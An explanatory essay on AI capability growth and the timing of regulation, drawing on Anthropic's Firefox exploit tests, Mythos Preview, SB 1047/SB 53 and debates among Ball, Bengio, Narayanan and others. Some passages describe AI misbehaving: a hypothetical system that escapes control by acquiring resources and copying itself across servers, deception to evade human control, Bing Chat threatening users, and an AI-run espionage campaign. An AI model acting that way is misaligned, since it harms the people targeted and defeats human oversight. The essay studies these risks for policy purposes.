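# How quickly AI can become dangerous, and when to regulate it

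## What it means for an AI model to be safe today and dangerous soon after

AI improves so fast that a model experts rightly judge harmless today may have a dangerous successor within months. Governments usually need years to pass a major law, so if they wait until the danger is clear, their rules may come too late.

A concrete example of this argument came from cybersecurity in early 2026. In March, Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in the Firefox web browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as highly severe. Anthropic then asked the same model to turn the flaws into exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw to make a system do what its owner forbids. The model produced two in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. The company wrote that the model was "currently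 far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them", and that this gave defenders the advantage. On 7 April, Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) quoted that sentence and reported that the situation had changed. A new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment.

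The March sentence was true of the model it described. The same post warned that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to last long, and urged software developers to use the time. By 7 April, Carlini and colleagues had been testing Mythos Preview for about a month, so the company already had the stronger model around the time outsiders were reading about the limits of the weaker one.

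### How developers make a model, and why ability arrives in steps

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that turn an input text into an output text. Developers build one in stages, and the first and most expensive is pre-training. In this stage, the network processes text one word at a time and assigns probabilities to the next word. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions in similar contexts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped write, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

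After pre-training, a model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour and weakens penalised behaviour. They then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, a web search, filters that block harmful requests, and "scaffolding" that lets the model plan and carry out a task over many steps. Finally, they release the model. Most leading companies keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall these open-weight models afterwards.

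Researchers may improve a model week by week, but the public sees progress in steps, when new models are released. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, according to TechRadar. Two months later, the company's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its tests, reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. Between releases, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell. An outsider who judges the state of AI by the models on sale will therefore underestimate it.

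Even the company developing a new model finds it hard to know in advance what the model will be able to do. Developers can forecast how well a larger model will predict text, because that measure improves along a smooth curve as computing power, data and model size grow. But they cannot use the curve to predict which particular skills will come with the improvement. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, writes that a laboratory paying for a large training run is buying a "mystery box". A company can therefore produce a model with dangerous skills without aiming to. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, and that the skill followed from general gains in coding, reasoning and working without supervision.

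### Why capability is not the same as risk

In AI policy, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A dangerous capability is one that would let such a model, or a person using it, cause large-scale harm. Examples in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and using deception to evade human control.

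A model can have a dangerous ability without causing harm. The two exploits that Opus 4.6 wrote for Firefox worked only in a test environment from which Anthropic had removed some of the browser's security features, most importantly the sandbox, which confines the code a web page runs. Those features would have made both exploits less effective against an ordinary copy of Firefox. In Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Grinstead of Mozilla similarly said that an attacker would have had to chain the flaws with other vulnerabilities. Mozilla was also able to assign several engineering teams to sort and fix more than 100 reports. Many open-source projects have only a handful of people and little security staff, so the same skill would be more useful to someone attacking them.

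Risk also depends on access: the same model can pose quite different risks when it is limited to a dozen vetted partners, sold to the public with filters, or free to download. Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it first gave the model to organisations that look after widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable. According to a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic needed safeguards that detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs before it could widen access. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that by early June the programme was growing to around 200 organisations and Anthropic planned to release models of this class to all its customers soon.

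A model's danger also depends on its uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other means available. A model that recites facts from a library book gives a would-be attacker very little uplift. Holden Karnofsky, in a primer that the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024, describes the ideal experiment for measuring it. Researchers would recruit determined people without relevant expertise, give one group the model along with search engines and textbooks, give a control group everything except the model, and compare how often each group succeeds at making a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment as described, so researchers approximate it with harmless stand-in tasks or cheaper question-and-answer tests.

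Other studies try to express uplift in money. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the yearly losses from several kinds of cyberattack, with and without AI in the attacker's hands. In most of its scenarios, the AI of the time raised the expected loss, most of all for one kind of phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). The expected loss fell in two scenarios, one of espionage and one of ransomware. These estimates are judgements by experts, and by language models standing in for experts, not counts of real attacks, so I would not rely on any single figure. Still, the two declines are a reminder that more capability does not automatically mean more harm.

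Society can also lower the risk from a capability that has already spread. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues call this "adaptation" in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They recommend it partly because controlling who builds and obtains advanced AI becomes harder as the number of developers grows.

Many proposed rules refer to capability, mostly because developers can measure it before release. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) lists what a proper assessment of cyber risk would need, including how cheaply attackers can adopt a tool, how their resources compare with the defenders', and how large the harm could be. Because all this is difficult to assess, it recommends using a model's capability level as a stand-in. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues instead that assessments should model the whole chain from capability to harm, because the link between the two depends so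 heavily on context.

The disagreement carries over to thresholds. In most such proposals, a threshold is a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must treat a model as dangerous and add safeguards. California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, starts from harm instead. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, it requires developers to set thresholds for catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that could contribute to a disaster that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in losses. Both approaches require someone to test the model. Such a test is called an evaluation, and its result depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's full ability. A capability threshold is a reasonable way to decide when a model needs safeguards, but a poor measure of how much harm will follow once the model reaches it.

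### Three ways in which a judgement of safety expires

Competent people may test a frontier model and conclude that it is not dangerous. The most familiar way for that conclusion to become outdated is for a more capable model to arrive, as in the Firefox case. The conclusion still holds for the old model, but it is now only weak evidence about AI in general.

A verdict that a model is safe can also become wrong without any change to the model's weights. Anderljung and colleagues observe that a carpenter can do more with better tools, and a model can likewise do more than it could when tested if it gains a calculator, a search engine or a better method of prompting. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews published improvements of this sort and estimates how much more computing power in training would have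 produced the same gains. Most were equivalent to using more than five times as much, and some to more than twenty times. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many people besides the developer can afford it.

Wider access to a model can also turn a tolerable risk into a serious one, even if the model gains no new abilities. In February 2023, Meta announced the language model LLaMA and let researchers apply for its weights. Anderljung and colleagues recount that within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, against Meta's terms. An assessment that assumed only a short list of approved researchers would have access would have been out of date within days.

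Finally, the first judgement may have been wrong. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, does better on hard problems when a user asks it to write out its reasoning, and according to Bowman people discovered this only several months after the model's broad release to the public. Anyone who had measured its reasoning before then would have set it too low. Karnofsky gives the general form of the problem: a model that seems to lack a dangerous ability in testing may show it under different prompts, with further training or with more tools. (Testers can err in the other direction as well, when a model has merely memorised the answers.)

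The GPT-3 example could count as either a new tool or a missed ability, and the border between them is not sharp. One way to draw it is to ask whether a diligent tester, using the methods of the day, could have brought out the ability. If so, the model was wrongly judged safe; if not, the judgment was right at the time but later became outdated. The obvious time to check a new model is just before release, but there is no such obvious time to check for the effects of better tools or leaked weights, and a mistaken judgment may go unnoticed until somebody uses the ability. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat their risk assessments after release, whenever significant new information about a model appears.

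### Warning time and response time

It would be harmless for a judgement that a model is safe to go out of date if everyone had time to react. Warning time is the time between the first convincing sign of a danger and the danger itself. Response time is how long a government or company needs to put a working safeguard in place once it decides to act. Waiting for evidence is safe only if the warning time is at least as long as the response time.

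Suppose a convincing sign appears in January and attackers will have the ability in October, which gives nine months of warning. If the safeguard takes six months to build, a government can wait for the sign, provided it decides by April. If the safeguard takes two years, work must begin fifteen months before the sign appears. Waiting is therefore safe only if the warning covers both the time spent deciding and the time spent acting.

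Real figures are rougher, but they already show that whether there is time to wait for the sign depends on who is responding. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June 2026, it expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and thought that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. Mozilla had fixed most of the Firefox flaws within weeks of the first report. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. On those figures, a well-staffed software team can wait for the sign and still respond in time, but a legislature that hasn't started drafting cannot.

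How much notice outsiders had also depends on what counts as the danger. If it is the mere existence of a model that can write exploits reliably, the March post gave them little or no notice, because Anthropic was testing such a model at about that time. If it is such a model in the hands of criminals, the notice was longer, because Anthropic held the model back. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this kind of delay an "adaptation buffer", meaning the limited time between an ability's appearance in the best models and its spread to everyone. Toner argues that the buffer always ends because a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reach, and a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and forecasters can do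 so by spotting a worrying ability earlier. Toner concedes that it may still be too short if progress is very fast, and does not apply the idea to AI systems that escape human control, a danger that does not depend on criminals obtaining the model.

People who disagree about when to regulate mostly disagree about these intervals. Anderljung and colleagues would act before the danger is clear, with safety standards, reporting duties and possibly licences, because they think dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and spread quickly. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball argues for waiting. He thinks that if evidence of catastrophic risk emerges, governments will have time to respond, and the evidence will help them write a better law. Ball was opposing a Californian bill, SB 1047. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Ball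 supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025, after newer models had impressed him. Karnofsky proposes if-then commitments, in which companies or regulators agree now that if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place, so that they settle the response before the warning sign appears.

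## The case for regulating before the danger is clear

In July 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues called for rules on frontier models, they wrote that the models then in use did not appear to have the dangerous capabilities they had in mind. They wanted the rules anyway. They aimed them at models that *could* have such capabilities, because a developer has to take most of the precautions before anyone knows what the model can do. Other researchers have made much the same case since, and so has one of the companies that would have to obey the rules. In outline it runs:

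1. AI abilities grow fast, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities the next model will have.
2. Some of the harm those abilities could do would be severe and impossible to undo.
3. Laws, regulators and treaties take years to build.
4. So governments must start building them while the models are still harmless.

### Where each author puts the weight

Anderljung and colleagues think the main problem is that AI models' abilities are hard to predict. A general-purpose model might be good at so many tasks that nobody can test them all, so they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could be dangerous. A dangerous ability discovered late would also be hard to contain, because others soon copy what a leading laboratory has done. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in November 2020, and two years later other researchers released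 a similarly capable model for anyone to use. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 on an attempt to recreate ChatGPT from Meta's LLaMA. If the copied skill had been dangerous, a legislature that acted after its discovery would have had to control copies already in circulation.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) worry most about irreversible harm. In their worst case, developers make an ordinary engineering mistake by training a system with a reward that captures only part of what they want, and the system ends up pursuing something else. If it is also good at hacking, persuasion and planning, it might acquire money and influence and copy itself across the world's servers, as computer worms do, until people can no longer stop it. They admit that researchers disagree about exactly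 how such risks would arise, but they would act anyway because "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". They want governments to build the capacity now to license the most capable systems and to halt their development, and they want large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

That comparison of losses is easier to accept for some of these measures than for others. A government that hires experts and drafts emergency powers loses little if the danger never comes, but halting development could mean losing a great deal.

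Bengio's 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, relies more on the slowness of institutions. Bengio argues against waiting until human-level AI exists to make rules for it, because nobody knows when it will arrive, and laws, regulators and treaties take many years and perhaps decades to put in place. The argument does not depend on human-level AI being close. Bengio thought that such AI might need new breakthroughs and that progress might stall.

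In *The Danger of Runaway AI* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2023), Tom Davidson worried mainly that if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, a dangerous system could emerge so suddenly that rules prompted by the first trouble would come into force too late. Davidson therefore wanted governments to license the developers of frontier models in advance. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* (2026), Davidson explained to Selcuk Gultasli why outsiders might see little of this coming. Progress that relies on more chips also relies on new data centres, which take months or years to build and are visible to people nearby. Better algorithms require no construction, so a company could advance very quickly in private. Davidson put the chance of such an acceleration within five years at around 50 percent but did not yet favour a pause. He wanted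 governments to have an international agreement ready instead, because they would not have time to negotiate one in a crisis.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), make the bleakest version of the argument, that there may be no warning time at all. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from the book's online supplement, compares AI with the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the American government that nuclear weapons were coming, but he could not have said that the first would be ready for testing in six years. With smarter-than-human AI, according to the supplement, there is "a strong chance that nobody will ever know until after it's too late" for other countries to do anything.

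### Why fast progress is not enough

The speed of progress is only one of the things that decide whether the warning time is longer than the response time. Suppose that ability rises by *g* points a year, that the first convincing sign of danger appears when it reaches level *s*, and that the danger itself begins at level *d*. Then

warning time = (*d* − *s*) / *g*

Suppose AI ability rises by two points a year and becomes dangerous six points above the first warning sign. A government then has three years of warning, so if it needs two years to put a safeguard in place, it can wait for that sign before acting. If progress doubles in speed, the warning shrinks to eighteen months and the safeguard arrives six months late, though a government that had cut its response time to one year would still be in time. If people first learn of the ability when somebody does harm with it, there is no warning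 at all, however slowly the technology moves.

Real ability does not rise steadily along a single scale, so nobody can assign values to these variables for an actual danger. But the calculation shows that the case for early action depends more on how hard abilities are to predict than on how fast they grow. A government that is able to act can manage a fast technology that gives early signs of danger, but not a slow one that gives none.

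Whether people can undo the harm affects how serious it is to act late, but not the timing. If they can repair the damage, a safeguard that comes six months late allows six months of damage, but if they can't, the safeguard may be useless.

In a shorter restatement of their case in January 2024, Anderljung and colleagues accepted that it depends on the circumstances. If AI development slows, they wrote, policy could become "more reactive" and respond after more harm has appeared. Yudkowsky and Soares make less allowance for circumstances, and their argument doesn't show when to start. If no sign will ever come, its absence is no guide to timing, and the same reasoning would have required action in 1996. The possibility of no warning justifies acting now only if there is also some reason to think that the danger could arrive before a response is ready. The supplement gives one such reason,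 which is that AI at the level of ChatGPT looked decades away in 2021 and arrived the following year. Surprises like that are a reason to distrust any confident date, including a distant one. This may be reason enough to begin work on a treaty that would take ten years to negotiate, but it is a much weaker reason to start early on a safeguard that a company can add in a month.

One more assumption is easy to miss. Rules written early have to fit a danger that nobody has yet seen.

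### The evidence dilemma

Some early rules already fit AI less well than they did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they apply to a model based on how much computing power was used to train it. Developers have since made models more capable by letting them use more computing power when answering, which a training threshold does not count.

Governments face what the same report calls an "evidence dilemma", because AI systems change quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. If governments act early, they may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to those risks.

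Evidence of danger is delayed partly because tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in use. Developers also often have commercial reasons to withhold what they know about a model's training data, safety problems and internal test results. Independent researchers cannot simply build a comparable model to study, because the cost of developing a leading one has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The report does not recommend which risk governments should take.

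In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra safeguards. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the companies could neither prove nor rule out that their models posed a biological weapons risk. A regulator who required proof of danger would have had no grounds to act against any of the three models, while one who required proof of safety would have had to block them all.

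Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think that a high bar of evidence favours delaying regulation, because it makes the evidence itself harder to get. Companies disclose what suits them. For example, in February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the faults but never published a report on their causes, so other developers could not learn from them. A good safety record is also weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it.

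Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that not knowing enough about the risks can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation, but is a reason to introduce process regulation. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including a register of frontier models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these measures and the United States had fully adopted one, a government institute for studying AI risks.

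They also point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. That is a good reason to ask who benefits from a demand for more evidence, but it does not make the demand wrong. Many people without a stake in an AI company make it too.

The argument about information is stronger, and it holds whether or not a danger is near. A register and incident reports let officials see signs of danger sooner and know more about the models when they have to act, so they have more warning and can respond faster. The burden on developers is mostly paperwork, some of which the largest ones already do.

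A reporting requirement does not by itself stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. An executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 required American developers to tell the government about their largest models. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that it was unclear what the government could do if a report revealed that a dangerous model was about to be released. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

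### Anthropic's eighteen months

In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months. Most of its evidence concerned how quickly AI was improving. In a year, the share of real programming problems that the best models could solve in one standard test had risen from about 2% to 49%. In ten months, scores on the hardest part of a test of advanced science had risen from 39% to 77%, compared with 81% for human experts. Anthropic wrote that the extra help models gave someone trying to build a weapon was still fairly small but growing quickly. It also warned that governments that delayed might end up legislating in a panic and pass rules that hamper progress without preventing harm.

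The eighteen months ran out in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The company had also warned, around October 2023, that models might pose real risks in cybersecurity and in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons within two to three years, or between late 2025 and late 2026. The warning was about right for cybersecurity. In late 2025 Anthropic disrupted what it describes as the first reported cyber-espionage campaign orchestrated by AI, and Mythos Preview followed a few months later. The evidence available in 2025 was too ambiguous to show whether the warning was also right about biological weapons. But Anthropic was partly forecasting its own products and could see unreleased systems that legislators could not, so its success is little evidence of how well a government could have made the same forecast from outside.

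Much of the American legislation that followed dealt with disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois that the company had supported. He wrote that the risks were now "clearly here" and worried that governments' first moves were at least a year behind the technology. He called for mandatory third-party testing and for a government power to block a model's release, much as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft.

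Amodei also said that Anthropic had not pressed for such powers earlier because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law, he argued, might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Dean Ball and others who favour waiting had made a similar argument. In practice, Anthropic, one of the most prominent advocates of early action, sought information early but left binding rules until it thought the danger was plain. When Mythos Preview arrived, Anthropic itself decided to keep it off general sale.

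## The case for waiting for evidence of danger

Dean Ball set out the case for waiting in 2024, when California's legislature was debating SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from future AI models. He thought such models were possible, and wrote that he would not necessarily be shocked if evidence of danger appeared soon. But AI research has stalled several times after a promising start, and he thought a hunch that it would not stall again could not justify an expensive law. He also thought the federal government was better placed than California to regulate frontier models, and expected clear evidence to push it to act.

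The bill's supporters replied that by then it would be too late. In Hyperdimensional, Ball answered that this reply makes sense only to someone who holds three beliefs at once:

1. Future models will leap from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe, which for SB 1047 meant damage of around $500 million.
2. Nobody will keep those models under control.
3. Governments will stay indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

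Ball found the first belief the most credible. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target than on the attacker's skill, so a model that had just become useful to hackers could do great harm by finding a valuable system with weak protection. Similarly, a model that could substantially help with biological weapons might let someone make a more harmful version of the COVID virus, although Ball thought the laboratory work would remain a serious obstacle.

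The second belief is true if control fails in any one of four ways, and Ball doubted each of them:

- A developer could publish the weights of the most capable model in the world. Ball thought that hardly anyone with the billions of dollars needed to build such a model would give away a dangerous one.
- A company that keeps its weights private could fail to stop misuse. Ball expected companies to notice, because a user who wants help with an attack must first get round the model's safeguards, and the attempts leave a pattern the company can detect.
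- Developers of open-weight models could catch up and publish something equally dangerous. Ball thought Meta and the French company Mistral had too much to lose, and he was impressed by how thoroughly Meta tested its models.
- A malicious group or state could build such a model itself. Ball thought terrorists would struggle to find the resources, and that a hostile state would ignore Californian law anyway.

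Ball rejected the third belief outright. During the pandemic, the American government took sweeping control of the economy and daily life within weeks and spent trillions of dollars. Ball admitted that the government handles slow crises such as the federal debt badly, but he thought it reacts aggressively to perceived threats. In an extreme case, it could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to seize an AI company's chips and intellectual property.

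### Does the case for early rules need all three beliefs?

Anyone who holds all three beliefs has good reason to want early rules, but a person with weaker beliefs can want early rules too. A sudden leap in ability could leave too little warning to respond in time, and so could steady progress if it is fast enough or if nobody measures it.

Ball's four doubts about control are also less reassuring together than separately. If, for illustration, each kind of failure had an independent 15% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all four would be 0.85⁴, or about 52%, so control would fail nearly half the time. One of the four failures also looks more likely than it did in 2024. Ball had considered Meta and Mistral, but Chinese companies publish capable models too. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a podcast interview from June 2026, he acknowledged that he had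 wrongly predicted that the Chinese company DeepSeek would stop publishing its best model by the end of March. His discussion of private companies covers misuse by their customers but not theft of the model weights, after which a company cannot monitor the people using the stolen model.

The third belief is much stronger than the case for early action requires, because a government can take a danger seriously and still respond too late. Even if a legislature starts work at the first sign of danger, an open-weight model may have the same ability before the law passes. Amodei shares this worry about timing, though he adds that slow lawmaking is often wise because governments have so much power.

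Replacing "indifferent" with "too slow" can make the scenario much more likely. If a leap has a 50% chance, a failure of control 48% and complete indifference 10%, the chance of all three is about 2%, which fits Ball's conclusion that the scenario is possible but unlikely. If the response only has to be too slow, and that has a 60% chance, the result is about 14%. These inputs are invented, and the events aren't independent, since a sudden leap would itself make a late response more likely. But Ball's argument relies heavily on the word "indifferent".

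The pandemic example shows that a frightened government can act within weeks. But the government in that example acted after the virus had begun to spread, and it used emergency measures. Ball promised that waiting would produce a better law, based on evidence and fitted to the real danger. Such a law takes time to write, so a government that waits for the evidence and then has only weeks to act may have to rely on emergency powers instead. Those powers might be enough to stop a company from releasing a model, but they would do little about a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

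### Slow adoption and the case for resilience

Another argument against early restrictions is that people take up new technology slowly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Methods can improve quickly, they argue, but the other two steps take decades. Factories gained little productivity from electric generators for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings and working practices around electric power. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their developers could not let them learn by crashing, whereas the program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself.

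Narayanan and Kapoor think most of AI's benefits and risks come from its use, so slow adoption would give people time to notice problems while they are small. They imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and breaks traffic laws on the way. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents from the many that have happened, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but AI catastrophe has neither a comparable record nor known rules. They therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it, whatever form it takes. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that institutions will have to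 react to effects nobody foresaw, and should not rely on "the false comfort of prediction".

A reviewer on the legal site Jotwell takes them to be saying that new AI safety laws would be premature. That is a fair account of their view of licences and bans on open-weight models, which they think would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if the controls failed. But they also support transparency requirements for developers, incident reports, whistleblower protection and early-warning systems, which they expect to help however AI develops. Casper and colleagues want governments to adopt several of these measures early.

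Slow adoption offers much less protection against deliberate misuse. A hospital may need years to change how it works, but a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept this and base their view of misuse on the balance between attackers and defenders instead. They point to automated tools for finding software flaws, which have outperformed unaided humans for years. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems.

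The same essay admits that attackers can gain the advantage for a while. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, and AI could cause another such period, with schools, hospitals and power grids especially exposed. Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer resilience to restrictions on AI companies, partly because open-weight models trail the best private ones by only a few months. But building resilience also takes time, probably a lot of it. It needs money from legislatures, cooperation between agencies and work by thousands of organisations, and they concede that the American government is not known for doing this well. If they are right, most of that work has to begin before there is clear evidence of danger.

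### Does the outside world limit the speed of progress?

Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, pressed Narayanan on these points in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* in April 2025. Narayanan claimed that AI systems must learn many tasks from failures in real use, which takes time, and that people do not like being test subjects. Cotra asked what if a system learned mostly from games, code and simulations, and then applied its skills to messier tasks. Narayanan agreed that this would count against his view, and said that a reliable general assistant that could send emails and book flights by 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment.

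Cotra's main fear, similar to Davidson's, was that companies might use AI mostly to speed up their own research, and the public would see only modest products until a far more capable system appeared. She also thought Narayanan was asking about the wrong date, because the first disaster could come from the least cautious user, though AI may well take decades to reach the most cautious hospital or law firm. Narayanan replied that he expected the effects on the outside world to be gradual, whatever happened inside the companies.

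When Cotra asked why he expected enough warning, Narayanan gave three reasons. He thought progress would be gradual by default, and that researchers could make it more gradual by measuring it properly. He also thought that without this assumption, the case for burdensome precautions would resemble the case for preparing for aliens who might land tomorrow. The third reason explains why a policymaker would want a warning, but it isn't evidence that one will come. It does make it fair to ask people who favour early restrictions to name something observable that would show the danger approaching.

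Cotra asked Narayanan whether he would change his mind if outsiders could see that AI systems inside the companies were leading teams, making purchases and moving large sums of money. He said that this would be very strong evidence, and that he supported rules to make such information available. Although they disagreed about how suddenly danger might arrive, they agreed that governments should require this disclosure first.

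Cotra and Narayanan disagreed about open-weight models. Cotra imagined an experiment in which AI enabled random high-school students to make smallpox. Narayanan would respond mainly by tightening checks on the sale of biological materials, but he could accept some kind of pause in AI development if open-weight models were not already as capable as the best private ones. Cotra pointed out that if the experiment took place in 2027, people might wish they had restricted open models in 2025. Narayanan thought the evidence did not justify such a restriction, and that governments would lose legitimacy if they imposed one to prevent a speculative harm. While governments wait, each capable model that a developer publishes makes a later pause less useful.

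### Bad rules that stay in place

Early rules can also do lasting damage, which was Ball's main worry in a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He gave the example of models that keep learning after release. Developers might let a model read a much longer record of its past work, which would require little change to the existing approach to regulation. Or they might build a model that constantly rewrites its own weights, which would pose quite different risks. Lawmakers who act before anyone knows which method will work could write rules for the wrong one.

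Ball was also unsure whether open-weight models would protect against over-powerful companies or prove a serious mistake, and he did not want a law to settle the question by accident. He also feared that a new regulator would not stick to catastrophic risk, because teachers, therapists and others whose jobs AI threatened would press it to protect them. He made an exception for dangers that people already understand well. For example, mathematicians know that a large enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, so it makes sense to introduce new methods in advance.

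His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested that governments could pass a rule early, see how it worked and improve it every year, since AI would always change too quickly for a perfect law. Wiblin also acknowledged that legislatures often don't revisit the rules they pass. An expiry date would help, but only if lawmakers were willing to let the rule lapse.

People who favour waiting often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. It released larger and larger versions over the following months and published the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The large-scale harm it had feared did not follow. This shows that even a model's own developer can overestimate its dangers, but the mistake did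 little harm because it delayed outside researchers by only nine months and OpenAI could reverse the decision at any time.

The history of encryption is a better example of the harm an early law can do. The American government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages, and it opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. According to the 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Undoing them took lawsuits and a change of policy, whereas OpenAI only had to upload a file to reverse its decision.

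### How Ball's position changed

Ball told 80,000 Hours that late amendments to SB 1047 had left him only moderately opposed to it. Within about a month of those amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. After using o1, Ball concluded that superhuman programming and mathematical reasoning were "well within sight". The new model and better relations with the bill's supporters led him to back its successor, SB 53, in 2025. He remarked that the delay had done little harm, because no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. But a jump in ability was enough to change Ball's mind without a disaster, so his position in practice was closer to that of his opponents than the 2024 essay suggests.

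In June 2026, Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that models with frightening cyber abilities had arrived about when he expected. He thought the Trump administration had first taken the risk too lightly, then overreacted after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary tests before release and, as the Center for American Progress points out, disclaimed any intention to create a mandatory licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball called the result a licensing system in all but name and wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

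Officials had not been indifferent, but waiting had not produced the careful law that Ball had hoped for. He told The Cognitive Revolution that about 20 people, most without much background in AI, were improvising the rules largely in secret, and that Congress and the public needed to be involved. By then Ball had a stake in the rules, because he had been hired by OpenAI and the government was limiting the release of several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, reported his new job a week before *What Should Be Done* appeared. However, he had disliked the idea of a central regulator long before he took the job.

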